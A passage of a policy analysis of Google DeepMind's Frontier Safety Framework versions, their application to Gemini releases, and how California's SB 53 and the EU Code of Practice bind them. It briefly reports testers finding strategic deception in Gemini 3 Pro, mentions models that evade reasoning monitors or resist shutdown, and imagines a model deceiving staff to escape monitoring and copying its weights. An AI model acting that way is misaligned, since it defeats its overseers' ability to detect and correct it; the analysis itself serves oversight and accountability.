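Google published a short card sooner than that, on 16 April. The first edition of *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) listed Framework evaluations among the tests run before the release but gave no results. In it, Google also wrote that reports on dangerous capabilities "will be published at regular cadences", with one "coming soon". Google published the results on 28 April. By the 9 May edition, it had removed the sentence about regular reports and wrote that model cards "may be updated from time-to-time".

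Google found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached no CCL but had set off the alert for one of the two cyber CCLs. Under Version 2.0, a model reached that CCL if it cut the cost of high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 4 of the 12 hard tasks in a new set of hacking tests, and Google thought a revised model might reach the CCL in the next few months. "Consistent with the Framework," it wrote, "we are putting in place a response plan". The plan included testing models more often and speeding up work on mitigations.

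Version 2.0 required an approved safety case only for a general availability release of a model that had reached a CCL. Gemini 2.5 Pro hadn't reached one, so the clause didn't apply to its release, whether or not that was general availability.

The "experimental" label would have mattered a great deal if the tests had put the model at the cyber CCL, because Google counted only releases "intended for production use" as general availability. It had said this release was for collecting feedback before production, and the first card described general availability as a later stage. An outsider could have objected that people were using the model for real work from the first day. Google could have replied that "intended" refers to its own purpose, so it didn't need an approved safety case. The label would have made no difference under versions 3.0 and 3.1.

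Google gave no dates for the Framework evaluations in the card, so it is unclear when it ran them. In the May edition, it removed the statement that it had held its evaluations "prior to release" and moved the Framework evaluations to their own section. It also said that its tests of Gemini 2.0 had given it confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a CCL. Google was relying on the safety buffer built into its alert thresholds, so it might have released Gemini 2.5 Pro based on the older model's results and tested the new one afterwards.

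Even proof of late testing would not have shown a breach of version 2.0, in which Google only intended to test "regularly". Such proof would have been little more useful under version 1.0, whose testing intervals were aims and were not tied to releases. Under version 3.0, Google could have argued that tests it finished in April were still "for" the March release.

Under version 3.1, a dated record showing that tests began after 25 March would be strong evidence of a breach, because the assessment has to come "prior to" the first external deployment. The exception for low-risk releases hardly fits a model that Google offered to everyone. Google's best defence would be that Gemini 2.5 Pro was only a new version of an older model. Google called it "the next iteration in the Gemini 2.0 series" in the first model card, but outsiders can't see whether the two models came from the same foundational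 training run.

Version 2.0 did make one firm promise that applied here, which was that a governance body would review and approve the response plan once a model had set off an alert. Google wrote in the card that its Responsibility and Safety Council had "made release decisions", but it didn't say who approved the plan. To show a breach, an outsider would have needed internal records, and even those might not have been enough. Version 2.0 set no deadline, so Google could have answered that the plan was still awaiting approval. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 don't promise this approval, so its absence wouldn't have breached them.

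Google carried out at least part of the plan. When it released a revised model in early May, it repeated some of the cyber tests. It relied on the earlier results for the other risks, where the March model had set off no alert.

### The letter from 60 parliamentarians

On 29 August 2025, the campaign group PauseAI published an open letter in which 60 British parliamentarians called Google DeepMind's delay in publishing safety information for Gemini 2.5 Pro a "failure to honour" its Seoul commitments. They also objected that Google wouldn't confirm whether the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had examined this one.

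In *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, Nolan (2025) reported that the signatories wanted Google to define deployment as the point when a model becomes publicly accessible and to publish its safety reports on a set timeline. They also wanted Google to name the outside testers of each model and give the dates of their work.

The Framework would not have supported their complaint, because Google didn't promise in version 2.0 to publish test results for any model.

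The signatories also argued that Google could not escape its obligations by calling a publicly accessible model "experimental". This argument is strongest when applied to Google's July 2023 White House pledge. Fortune (2025) described the pledge as an agreement to publish reports on major public releases of models more powerful than the state of the art, and an experimental model is still public if anyone can use it.

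Google replied that it was "fulfilling our public commitments", including those made in Seoul, and that its models undergo checks by AISI and others "as part of our development process". But it told TIME that it had shared the model with AISI only after the 25 March release. Both statements can be true if a model is still in development after its public release, which is what Google had used "experimental" to mean.

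In its background notes to the letter, PauseAI argued that Google had violated the "spirit" of the first Seoul commitment, on assessing risks, by publishing its first safety report so late and leaving out external testing. It also argued that Google had "explicitly violated" the eighth, on explaining the role of outsiders, by not saying whether governments were involved in testing, even when reporters asked.

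PauseAI was right to treat the first and eighth commitments differently. The first is about assessing risks and sets no deadline for a model card, so publishing one after 22 days did not break its wording. The eighth has no deadline either, but it includes a duty to explain, which is hard to reconcile with Google's silence in response to a direct question. Google could have pointed out that the updated card mentioned "third-party external testers", though that explained very little. It eventually told TIME that AISI, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis had all received the model. Until then, an outsider had a good case under the Seoul text that Google had breached the eighth commitment.

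Less than four weeks after the letter, Google published version 3.0, which replaced "general availability" with "external deployments". The new term was close to the definition the signatories had asked for. The timing doesn't prove that the letter caused the change, and the new wording applies to approving releases, not to publishing results.

### Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

Google published its results for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on the day it released the model. The *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reported that the model had reached the alert threshold for CBRN weapons and still met the one for cyber attacks. Eight internal and seven external experts had tried to get the model's help with attack scenarios. They estimated that it was substantially more useful than web searches for some parts of an attack. Google wrote that it needed further study to decide whether the model had reached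 the CBRN CCL.

The release clause in version 2.0 applies to each CCL a model "has reached", and Google didn't know whether Deep Think had reached this one. If the phrase refers to the model's actual capabilities, releasing Deep Think without a safety case would have risked a breach that might be discovered later. If it refers to Google's own conclusion, Google could have released the model without one while it was still undecided. Google took the cautious course and wrote a safety case, which the Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed before the launch.

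Google could also have argued that this was not a general availability release. Only subscribers to a plan that cost $250 a month could use the model (Willison, 2025, *Deep Think in the Gemini app*). But a high price may not count as a significant restriction on users, since anyone willing to pay could subscribe.

An outsider could not have shown a breach here. Version 2.0 required the governance body to find the safety case adequate, while Google wrote only that the council had "reviewed" it. But the council also made the release decisions, so the launch implies that the council found the safety case adequate.

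In the model card, Google described its conduct in firmer language than it used in the Framework. "We intend to evaluate" in version 2.0 became "We evaluate" in the card. Google also wrote that its security was already aligned with RAND level 2, "the level required" for the CBRN CCL, although version 2.0 only recommends that level. An audit could have shown this statement to be false, so an outsider could hold Google to more on security under the model card than under the Framework.

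Version 1.0 would not have required a safety case for Deep Think. Under versions 3.0 and 3.1, the price would not have mattered, but Google could still have disputed whether the model had reached the CCL. That dispute matters less under version 3.1 because a model that might be at the CBRN CCL is very likely to be at the TCL, which also triggers a release review.

### Gemini 3 Pro

In its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025), Google reported that later analysis had confirmed that Deep Think had not reached the CBRN CCL. Google also reported that Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model that scored better on some biology tests, had not even reached the CBRN alert threshold.

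Google had changed the threshold in the meantime. In version 2.0, a model reached the CBRN CCL if it could significantly help a "low-resourced actor" and so substantially increase that actor's ability to cause mass casualties. In version 3.0, the model's help had to result in "additional expected harm at severe scale". Google considers the new approach better matched to real-world harm. It also had evidence, some of it from outside testers, that Gemini 3 Pro gave attackers little help. But it didn't report how the model would have done under the old definition, so readers can't tell how much of the difference came from the change in wording.

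Gemini 3 Pro reached the cyber alert threshold. It solved 11 of the 12 hard tasks in the older set of hacking tests, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. In the spring, Google had argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro was below the CCL partly because it struggled with most of the hard tasks, which Google called "representative of real-world scenarios". That argument would be hard to make for Gemini 3 Pro. Google instead relied on 13 new tasks that simulate whole attacks. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them from start to finish, and Google concluded that it was below the CCL.

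Harder tests were a reasonable response, and Google had begun developing them because it expected the old ones to become inadequate. But Google hasn't specified in the Framework which tests decide whether a model has reached a CCL, so it can replace them without breaking any promise.

An outsider who disagreed would have had a better chance of showing a breach under version 2.0. Suppose a security researcher had shown that Gemini 3 Pro cut the cost of major attacks to a tenth of what it was with 2024 technology. The model would have met version 2.0's definition of the cyber CCL, and Google would have broken that version if it had made the model generally available without an approved safety case. Under version 3.0, Google could have accepted the researcher's figure and answered that the expected harm was not "severe".

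Google wrote that it had "deemed" the model acceptable for deployment, in line with the Framework's criteria. Under version 3.0, that judgment followed automatically once Google found the model to be below every CCL. Google added that the launch had gone through its "internal decision making processes", but didn't name the council it had credited in the two earlier cards. It mentioned continued mitigations for cyber risk but no response plan, though it may have had one.

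Google also ran its full set of CBRN tests on "a similar earlier version" of the model. It did only limited CBRN testing on the final version, because its general tests had shown no "material capability change". Version 3.0 of the framework explicitly allowed this kind of reuse. Version 3.1 doesn't explicitly allow it, but Google could still argue that both were versions of the same model.

Two findings from outside testers would have received more attention under version 3.1. One was that the model had "moderate" potential for radiological and nuclear misuse, on a scale from minimal to catastrophic. Google would have had to decide whether this meant the model had reached the CBRN TCL.

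The other was a "substantial propensity for strategic deception" in limited circumstances. The stealth TCL depends on a model's ability to evade oversight, so this propensity alone would probably not have put the model at that level. Gemini 3 Pro passed only one of four stealth tests and three of eleven situational awareness tests.

### Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026, and *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) described the model as "rolling out soon". *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders* (Riley, 2026) reported that cybersecurity defenders would get access first. Google published the model's safety report in October.

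Under version 3.1, Google had to assess the model before the first defenders received it. The later date of the safety report doesn't show a breach, because "prior to" applies to the assessment, not its publication. To show a breach, an outsider would need to know when the defenders first got access and when Google finished its tests.

Google might also rely on the exception for low-risk releases to trusted testers. That would be hard to argue if the defenders were using the model to protect real systems, because they would be customers as much as testers.

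In the October report, Google found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although the model was automating some parts of the work. The finding is relevant to the CCL for models that substantially speed up AI progress. Suppose leaked figures showed that progress inside Google had reached 1.5 times its historical rate. Under version 2.0, Google could have replied that its own example of a substantial acceleration was "2x". Without that figure, Google and its critics would have to argue about whether 1.5 times is substantial, an argument the critics might win.

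## What does the law add to the Framework's own words?

Since 1 January 2026, California's attorney general has been able to sue Google for failing to follow its own safety framework. If the two sides disagreed about whether AI progress had accelerated "substantially", a judge could decide. Separate European Union rules require Google to show a regulator how it manages the most serious risks from its models.

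In Abbott and colleagues' terms, both systems add obligation and delegation, which the Framework lacked. They add less precision, because Google still writes most of the text it has to follow.

A voluntary document can gain legal force in several ways. Legislators can order a company to follow whatever it has published, as they did in California. A company can use the document to show a regulator that it is meeting another legal duty, which is roughly how the EU's system works. A company can also break the law if the document's public claims are false.

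### California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a week after Google published version 3.0. The law's duties took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review. Most of them apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue of over $500 million in the previous year. Google easily meets the revenue test, and its largest models almost certainly exceed the computing threshold.

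The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires such a company to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The words "comply with" make the company's own promises legally binding. Google could therefore break the law by releasing a model at a CCL without the approval that version 3.1 calls for, even if the model never hurt anyone.

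Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on how serious it is. The maximum for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year, and a far smaller share for Google. The statute doesn't explain how to count violations, so a court might treat a month without a required assessment as one violation or as several. A lawsuit could also harm Google more than the fine, since the company might have to hand over internal records.

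Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. A campaign group such as PauseAI could send the attorney general its evidence.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, about how a company manages it, and about whether a large company is following its framework. A company has a defence if its statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances.

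This ban matters for the Framework's present-tense sentences. In version 3.1, Google writes that "we conduct" a capability assessment before a new model's first external deployment. If Google skipped the assessment, it would break its framework if that sentence is a promise, or make the sentence false if it only describes what Google does. Google could still defend a description that was true when published, but it gains much less from the ambiguity than it did in 2025.

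The ban also covers statements outside the Framework. If Google wrote in a model card that a model's weights had level 2+ security when they didn't, the statement itself could be illegal, even though the Framework only recommends that level.

The law has a narrower subject than the Framework. AGORA's text defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident also has to involve one of three kinds of behaviour by the model:

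- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyber attack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, with no meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

If a criminal gang used the hacking model as an assistant but directed the attack on its own, the attack might fall outside this definition, even though Google's cyber CCL addresses this kind of help. Large-scale manipulation of people's beliefs isn't on the list either.

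It is therefore unclear whether Google's duty to comply covers the whole Framework. The attorney general could argue that Google published a single document and has to follow all of it. Google could answer that the law defines a framework as protocols for catastrophic risks, so the Framework's clauses on manipulation are voluntary.

California's definition is stricter than the Framework in one way: it excludes information only if people can already get it in a similar form from "a source other than a foundation model". Google's Framework allows the company to count a rival's poorly guarded model as a reason why its own model adds little risk. California's definition would still cover the danger despite the rival's model, although Google could still argue that the remaining risk was acceptable.

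SB 53 also makes it easier for the state to get evidence from employees. People who work on a release can see whether a governance body approved it, which outsiders usually can't. If employees who work on these risks have reasonable cause to believe that Google has violated the law, the company may not retaliate against them for telling the attorney general. It must also give them a way to raise concerns anonymously inside the company.

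### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* explains one way to meet those duties, and Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote its part on safety and security.

Kroet (2025) reported on 30 July 2025 that Google would sign the Code, although its president of global affairs still worried that the Code and the AI Act could slow AI development in Europe. Google wrote in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that it hoped the Code would give Europeans access to secure, first-rate AI tools. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* now lists Google as a signatory.

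Signatories can follow the Code to show that they comply with the AI Act, although the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* explains that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A signatory that departs from the Code hasn't necessarily broken the Act, but it loses the simplest way of showing compliance.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission could start to enforce them on 2 August 2026. The Commission's powers include demanding information, getting access to a model and ordering a recall. The AI Act also allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so Google risks far larger fines than in California.

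Like SB 53, the Code requires signatories to follow their own frameworks. They "will implement the processes and measures outlined in their Framework". They must also give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days of approving it.

Before putting a model on the market, a signatory sends the AI Office a report on it. The report has to justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, describe the conditions under which that justification would fail, and include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. An outsider who doubted Google's conclusion that Gemini 3 Pro was below the cyber CCL had only Google's summary to examine. With samples, a regulator could check whether a test measured what Google claimed.

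### New York and federal consumer law

New York's RAISE Act resembles California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on changes that brought it closer to the California law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, an older and broader law, bans deceptive practices in commerce. The Commission considers whether a claim is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The claim doesn't have to involve a catastrophic risk, so the ban could cover a false claim that Google had tested a model for harmful manipulation.

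The claim has to matter to customers, though, and few people choose a chatbot by reading its maker's safety framework, although a hospital buying access to Gemini might. Even then, vague wording gives the Commission little basis for a case, because a statement that Google "may" do something hardly misleads anyone if Google then doesn't.

### Is the Framework Google's legal document?

Google doesn't state in version 3.0 or 3.1 that it relies on the Framework under either law. The only reference to SB 53 in version 3.1 is a footnote linking to Anthropic's announcement about its own compliance. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet California's requirements. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* reports that OpenAI also published a separate document and that Google "doesn't appear to have followed suit".

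The Framework's wording suggests that Google wrote it with the EU Code in mind. In versions 3.0 and 3.1, Google promises an earlier review if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that the Framework's adequacy or its own adherence has been "materially undermined". The Code has almost the same trigger. Both versions also refer to mitigations "being circumvented, deactivated, or subverted", a phrase that appears verbatim in the Code's passage on safety margins.

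Google used the EU's term "systemic risk" once in version 3.0, in the clause on yearly updates, and replaced it with "significant and severe risk" in version 3.1. In the new section on governance, Google wrote that it allocates responsibilities "across all levels of the organization". The same phrase appears in the Code's request that signatories do this.

Some additions in version 3.1 also fit SB 53. The law requires a framework to cover how the company responds to critical safety incidents and how its internal governance works. Version 3.1 adds a passage on incidents and a short section on governance, subjects on which version 3.0 had little. SB 53 also requires a framework to explain how the company decides that it has "substantially modified" a model. In version 3.1, Google writes that it determines "whether a substantial modification has been made".

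Google also has a legal reason to treat the Framework as the one California's SB 53 requires it to publish. If the Framework didn't count and Google had published nothing else, Google would already be breaking the law.

The position under the EU Code is less clear, because signatories can publish a summary and give the AI Office a fuller version. The Code requires a framework to include an estimate of when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its models have already reached. Version 3.1 contains no such estimate, so Google may have given the AI Office a longer document.

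A single document benefits the public because Google could otherwise put only the legal minimum in a separate compliance document and argue that the Framework was still voluntary. The GovAI post tentatively supports Google's choice, arguing that separate documents weren't necessary. The disadvantage is that Google's lawyers now have a reason to look for legal risk in every promise in the Framework.

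### The incentive to write "may"

SB 53 gives Google a stronger reason to write "may" instead of "will" in the next version of the Framework. In 2024, the worst likely result of a broken promise was bad publicity. Under SB 53, if Google publishes the sentence "we will test our most capable model every six months", a missed test could cost it up to $1 million. If it instead writes "we may test more often if progress speeds up", nothing it does could breach that sentence.

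The same goes for "recommend". A duty to comply with a recommendation adds very little, so the attorney general could hardly sue Google just for giving a model at the cyber CCL less than level 2+ security.

A company that promises a lot and falls slightly short therefore faces more legal risk than one that promises almost nothing. This could encourage companies to write vaguer commitments, but a judge might interpret an unclear sentence differently than the company intended, and customers and regulators might distrust a document full of qualifiers.

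The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) observes that Google DeepMind and four other companies published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that these have "weak teeth". It notes that they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear decision-makers. One would expect this if the law made it easier for companies to add pages than to make exact promises.

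The evidence from Google's revisions is mixed. Google dropped its sixfold testing interval in February 2025, before SB 53 was final and before the EU had published its Code, so fear of penalties under them probably doesn't explain that change. Version 3.1, the first to appear after SB 53 took effect, is firmer in some places. Google is unlikely to have promised an assessment "prior to" a model's first release if it only wanted to avoid liability.

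The ban on misleading statements might discourage companies from speaking at all. A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that companies are probably safest saying nothing about catastrophic risk in interviews or blog posts. The good-faith defence should protect an employee who gives an honest opinion, but a cautious company may still choose to say nothing.

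Legislators may have had little choice but to rely on companies' own documents. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the strictest state proposals failed, while more modest ones that mirror industry practice became law.

### What the law requires whatever Google writes

Both systems also contain duties that Google can't weaken by redrafting the Framework. In California, these are mostly duties to publish. A framework has to cover ten topics, including thresholds, mitigations, security, outside assessment and risks from a company's internal use of its models.

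SB 53 only requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each topic, so a weak approach can satisfy the law. If version 3.1 meets the requirement on outside assessment, it does so mainly by stating that Google reviews external evaluations "as appropriate" and involves external experts "as needed". The requirement on governance is just as loose. Google's (2026) report on its responsible AI work names a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind that approves model releases, but version 3.1 doesn't mention this forum.

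The duty to publish a transparency report is stronger. By the time a large developer deploys a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of an old one, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. The Framework has no such deadline, and one would have addressed the main complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro.

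A company could still try to delay its report by calling a release "experimental". SB 53 doesn't count a release as deployment if its "primary purpose" is to develop or evaluate the model. That exception fits a release to a small group of testers much better than a release to the public, but the statute doesn't limit how many people can use the model.

SB 53 requires a company to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any catastrophic risk assessment for models it uses internally. Summaries are due every three months unless the company sets another reasonable schedule. This partly fills the Framework's gap on models that Google's staff use for months before release. However, the requirement covers "any assessment", so it doesn't clearly force Google to assess every such model.

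The EU Code is more detailed about what a company has to do. It requires signatories to run lighter tests throughout a model's life, at trigger points they must describe and justify. A trigger can be a period of time or an amount of training compute, like the figures in version 1.0, or a stage of development. Google's check is triggered by a stage of development, the end of a post-training run, so the Code doesn't oblige Google to bring back the sixfold rule.

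The Code also contains the rule on stopping that Google removed from the Framework. Signatories "will only proceed" with developing, selling or using a model if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. If the hacking model failed that test during training, Google would have to make the risks acceptable before continuing. In version 3.1 of the Framework, by contrast, Google exempts further development from its condition on deployment mitigations.

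Google would still decide whether the risks were acceptable, but under tighter rules. It has to set "measurable" risk tiers, explain why its criteria keep risks acceptable, and leave a safety margin for errors, such as tests that fail to bring out everything a model can do. Google's wording for the cyber CCL, "additional expected harm at severe scale", is hard to measure without a figure for "severe", and the AI Office could ask for one.

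Some of the Code's words are as vague as Google's. For example, Samwald and colleagues use "appropriate" throughout, but they define it as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or reducing systemic risk, and say the whole chapter should be interpreted in light of that purpose. Google's Framework uses "as appropriate" without defining it. Somebody other than the company also interprets the Code, just as somebody other than the driver interprets "do not drive recklessly".

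### The yearly review

Google replaced the yearly update in version 3.0 with a yearly review in version 3.1, which brought its promise close to the legal minimum. SB 53 requires a large developer to review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate".

The EU Code requires an assessment every 12 months, starting from when the company puts its model on the market, or sooner if there are reasonable grounds. The company must then make an update without undue delay, but again only "as appropriate". Version 3.0 went further than both laws, since neither requires a new version every year.

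Google kept the older promise, since it published version 3.1 less than seven months after version 3.0. The new wording would make a difference if no further version appears by 17 April 2027. The attorney general would then have to show that Google hadn't carried out a review, whereas under the old wording the lack of a new version would be almost complete proof that Google had broken its framework, and therefore arguably SB 53.

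There was a good reason to change the sentence. In Version 3.0, Google promised a yearly update and then listed the updates it "may" make after its assessment, "where necessary". If the assessment found nothing to improve, Google would still have had to publish a new version, and it might have changed a few words only to meet the deadline.

Google could have fixed this by promising to publish the result of each review, even just a paragraph explaining why it had changed nothing. Under version 3.1, the assessment goes to "the appropriate corporate governance bodies", and Google does not promise to publish it.

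The EU Code requires Google, as a signatory, to record in each assessment "any instances of, and reasons for, non-adherence" to its own rules since the last one. If there is a risk of further lapses, Google must also plan how to prevent them. The Framework mentions an assessment of Google's adherence, but neither version spells out these requirements. The AI Office can also ask for the records behind Google's key decisions on risk.

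### Telling the authorities

Google uses the verb "aim" for sharing information with governments in versions 2.0, 3.0 and 3.1. In the two latest versions, it aims to share information only where this "will facilitate safety of frontier AI", even when it judges that a model at a CCL poses an unmitigated and material risk. It does not name an authority or set a deadline.

SB 53 and the EU Code set deadlines, but mostly for incidents that have already happened. The table shows how the rules would apply to the hacking model.

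| Event | Framework, version 3.1 | SB 53 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google finds that the model is at the cyber CCL and its safeguards don't work, but nobody has misused it | Google aims to tell the authorities if it judges the risk unmitigated and material | No incident report | No incident report, but the AI Office gets a report on the model before it goes on the market |
| Thieves copy the weights and nobody is hurt | The same aim, on the same condition | No incident report | Report within 5 days if the breach is serious |
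| An attacker uses the stolen copy against a hospital and a patient dies | The same aim, on the same condition | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Report within 10 days, or 2 if the attack seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure |
| The model deceives Google's staff to get around monitoring, outside a test, in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk | The same aim, on the same condition | Report within 15 days | Depends on the harm, but within 5 days if the model copies out its own weights in a serious breach |

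California's time limit starts at the discovery of the incident, and the EU's starts when the company learns that its model was involved. A regulator who knows the start date and the date of the report can tell whether the company was late, but nobody could tell that from Google's "aim".

The second row shows the largest difference between the two legal systems. In California, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death, injury, or harm on the law's catastrophic scale. By then, the thieves may have had the hacking model for months. Under the EU Code, the theft itself is a reason to report, which gives a government time to warn likely targets.

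Google's clause in the first row covers the period before anyone has used a dangerous model to cause harm, which the incident rules miss. That is the best time to tell a government about the model. A firm promise to do so would have added more to the law than most other sentences in the Framework. Google could have written that it "will" inform a named authority within a fixed number of days of reaching its conclusion, while keeping the right to withhold trade secrets.

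The public may learn little from these reports. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, though the state must publish anonymous, combined information about them once a year, starting on 1 January 2027. Secrecy is sensible for details that could help an attacker, but outsiders will often be unable to tell whether Google reported an incident.

### Version 3.1's list of changes

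At the end of version 3.0, Google listed only the dates of the earlier versions. At the end of version 3.1, it listed six changes:

- TCLs for CBRN risks
- the merger of misalignment with AI research
- Security Level 2+
- more detail on risk management
- a description of internal governance
- a glossary

Google describes these changes with the verbs "introduced", "incorporated", "outlined" and "included". Someone who read only the list would conclude that Google had only added to the Framework. Several wording changes are either missing from the list or covered only by its general item on risk management.

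| Change in version 3.1 | Direction | In Google's list? |
|---|---|---|
| "Will be updated" yearly became "will be reviewed" | Looser | No |
| "Reliably prevent" became "prevent" | Slightly weaker | No |
| A large gain in performance no longer triggers an assessment by itself | Looser | Only as "more detail" |
| The first assessment has to come "prior to" release | Firmer | Only as "more detail" |
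| "If, for example" became "if" in the conditions for acceptable risk | Firmer | Only as "more detail" |

Google's list looks more like a summary of new features than an attempt to hide bad news, because it leaves out improvements as well as losses. But such a summary may not satisfy the law.

When a large developer makes a "material modification" to its framework, SB 53 gives it 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. For version 3.1, the deadline was 17 May 2026. The statute doesn't define "material" or require a company to list every change.

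The TCLs and level 2+ are surely material, and Google briefly explained the purpose of both in the text. The new condition on assessing later versions is probably material too, because it affects which updates Google has to assess. Google gave no reason for making this condition a requirement, though it could argue that it had only clarified the rule in version 3.0.

The change from "updated" to "reviewed" is harder to judge. Google withdrew a promise that anyone could check, which seems material to people who relied on it. But Google could reply that California law requires only a yearly review, and a court might well agree. Removing the word "reliably" changed none of Google's duties, so it is unlikely to be material.

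The EU Code is stricter because it has no materiality test. For "any update", a signatory must include a changelog "describing how and why" it changed the framework. METR (2025) gives the changelog its own heading in an outline of a framework that would satisfy the Code. Google's list describes six changes to the Framework but gives a reason for only one, level 2+. If Google gave the AI Office nothing more than this list, it did not fully meet the Code's requirement.

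## How have analysts read the changes?

Much of the disagreement among reviewers comes from what they chose to assess. Those who judged a new version of the Framework as a whole have mostly called it an improvement, while those who compared particular clauses have mostly found losses. Even the most favorable reviewers found important gaps.

### Versions 1.0 and 2.0

Within days of version 1.0's publication in May 2024, Stein-Perlman concluded that the framework contained no commitments. It does contain a few loose ones, such as the promise to formulate a response plan, but he was looking for advance commitments to particular safety practices, and Google had made none.

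He still found Google's description of its testing plans helpful, and the plans seemed reasonable to him. Ideally, a company would publish both its hard commitments and its expectations, and make clear which were which. A company that published only its expectations shouldn't get much credit.

Stein-Perlman also thought Google's thresholds looked high. He estimated that a model at six of the seven CCLs would be a very big deal even apart from any catastrophe. But he argued that nobody could call a threshold too high without knowing which safeguards came with it, and Google hadn't decided that yet.

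Mowshowitz agreed in June 2024 that the document was weak and unambitious. He set a lower bar for publishing a framework, because outsiders can criticise a plan only after seeing it. Much of his review covered subjects the document left out, such as persuasion, misaligned models and dangers nobody had thought of. One reader replied that persuasion shouldn't be a priority, since AI research, autonomy and cyber attacks were much more likely to lead to extreme risks. Google added its manipulation threshold fifteen months later.

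Apart from the frameworks' wording, he also considered who would apply them. He thought OpenAI's framework would be pretty good if OpenAI followed its spirit, but he doubted that it would, because he believed the company had broken earlier public promises. He also noted that OpenAI shared its models with Microsoft, which OpenAI's framework didn't bind, whereas Google's framework covered all of Google.

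In February 2025, Mowshowitz called version 2.0 a definite step forward, with a few steps back. Version 2.0 has the softest language of the four versions, measured by its rates of "will" and "may", but he was mainly judging its contents. He welcomed the new part on deceptive alignment, the security level for each CCL, the short section on governance and the intention to share information with governments. He also preferred the new threshold for AI research because it was closer to what people worry about. The new threshold is a doubling of overall progress, while the old one was a tripling of algorithmic progress.

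The steps back included the loss of the sixfold rule. Mowshowitz also worried that Google had set the new CBRN and cyber thresholds much higher than the old ones, so that a model could become quite dangerous before reaching them.

Google had no mitigation for models that could evade monitoring of their reasoning. Mowshowitz accepted this as an honest answer to a hard problem, provided Google was committing to stop if it built such a model before finding a solution. Version 2.0 contained no such commitment.

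### Few close readings of version 3.0

Version 3.0 changed more than version 2.0 in some respects, but few analysts published detailed readings of it. Press coverage focused on the new risks. SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind expands frontier AI safety framework to counter manipulation* (2025) reported that Google was strengthening its oversight and extending safety reviews to models that might resist shutdown or human control. iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* emphasised manipulation and wider oversight of internal deployments.

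Both outlets were right that the Framework covered more, but its extension to models that resist control was less firm than it sounds because Google called that part "illustrative only".

SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how AI companies manage risk, read the changes most closely. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, its researchers listed five changes between versions 2.0 and 3.0 that lowered Google's marks: less detail on monitoring after release, optional updates to safety cases, less precise CCLs, the comparison with competitors' models, and the removal of the councils' names.

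All five are real losses, but the list leaves out the same version's gains, such as the wider release review and the removal of the condition on other companies' conduct. It also omits the deletion of the sentence about pausing, which later reviewers treated as one of Google's most serious retreats.

The researchers' main complaint was that Google hadn't explained the changes. They accepted that a company might weaken a public promise after learning that the promise was a poor one, or might change its text without changing its practice. Outsiders can't tell which has happened unless the company gives its reasons. For comparison, they cited Anthropic, which in February 2026 dropped its pledge to pause unilaterally but published a long argument for the change.

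### Version 3.1 and Google's own account

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by a GovAI researcher, called the new version a "meaningful improvement", mainly because of the TCLs, which make Google act before a risk becomes severe, and the stronger security level for misuse risks. It said other companies should consider thresholds like the TCLs if they didn't already have them.

The main criticism came from the same comparison with other companies. Google says it may involve outside parties "as needed", but doesn't specify when, in what role or with what information. Anthropic has said it will seek outside review of its risk reports under certain conditions. The GovAI researcher wanted similar commitments from Google and more substance in the section on governance.

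The post also raises a problem with the two CBRN thresholds, which differ only in whether they refer to "significant" or "severe" harm. Google doesn't explain how to tell these apart in practice, so two assessors could agree about everything a model can do and still disagree about whether it needs a safety case.

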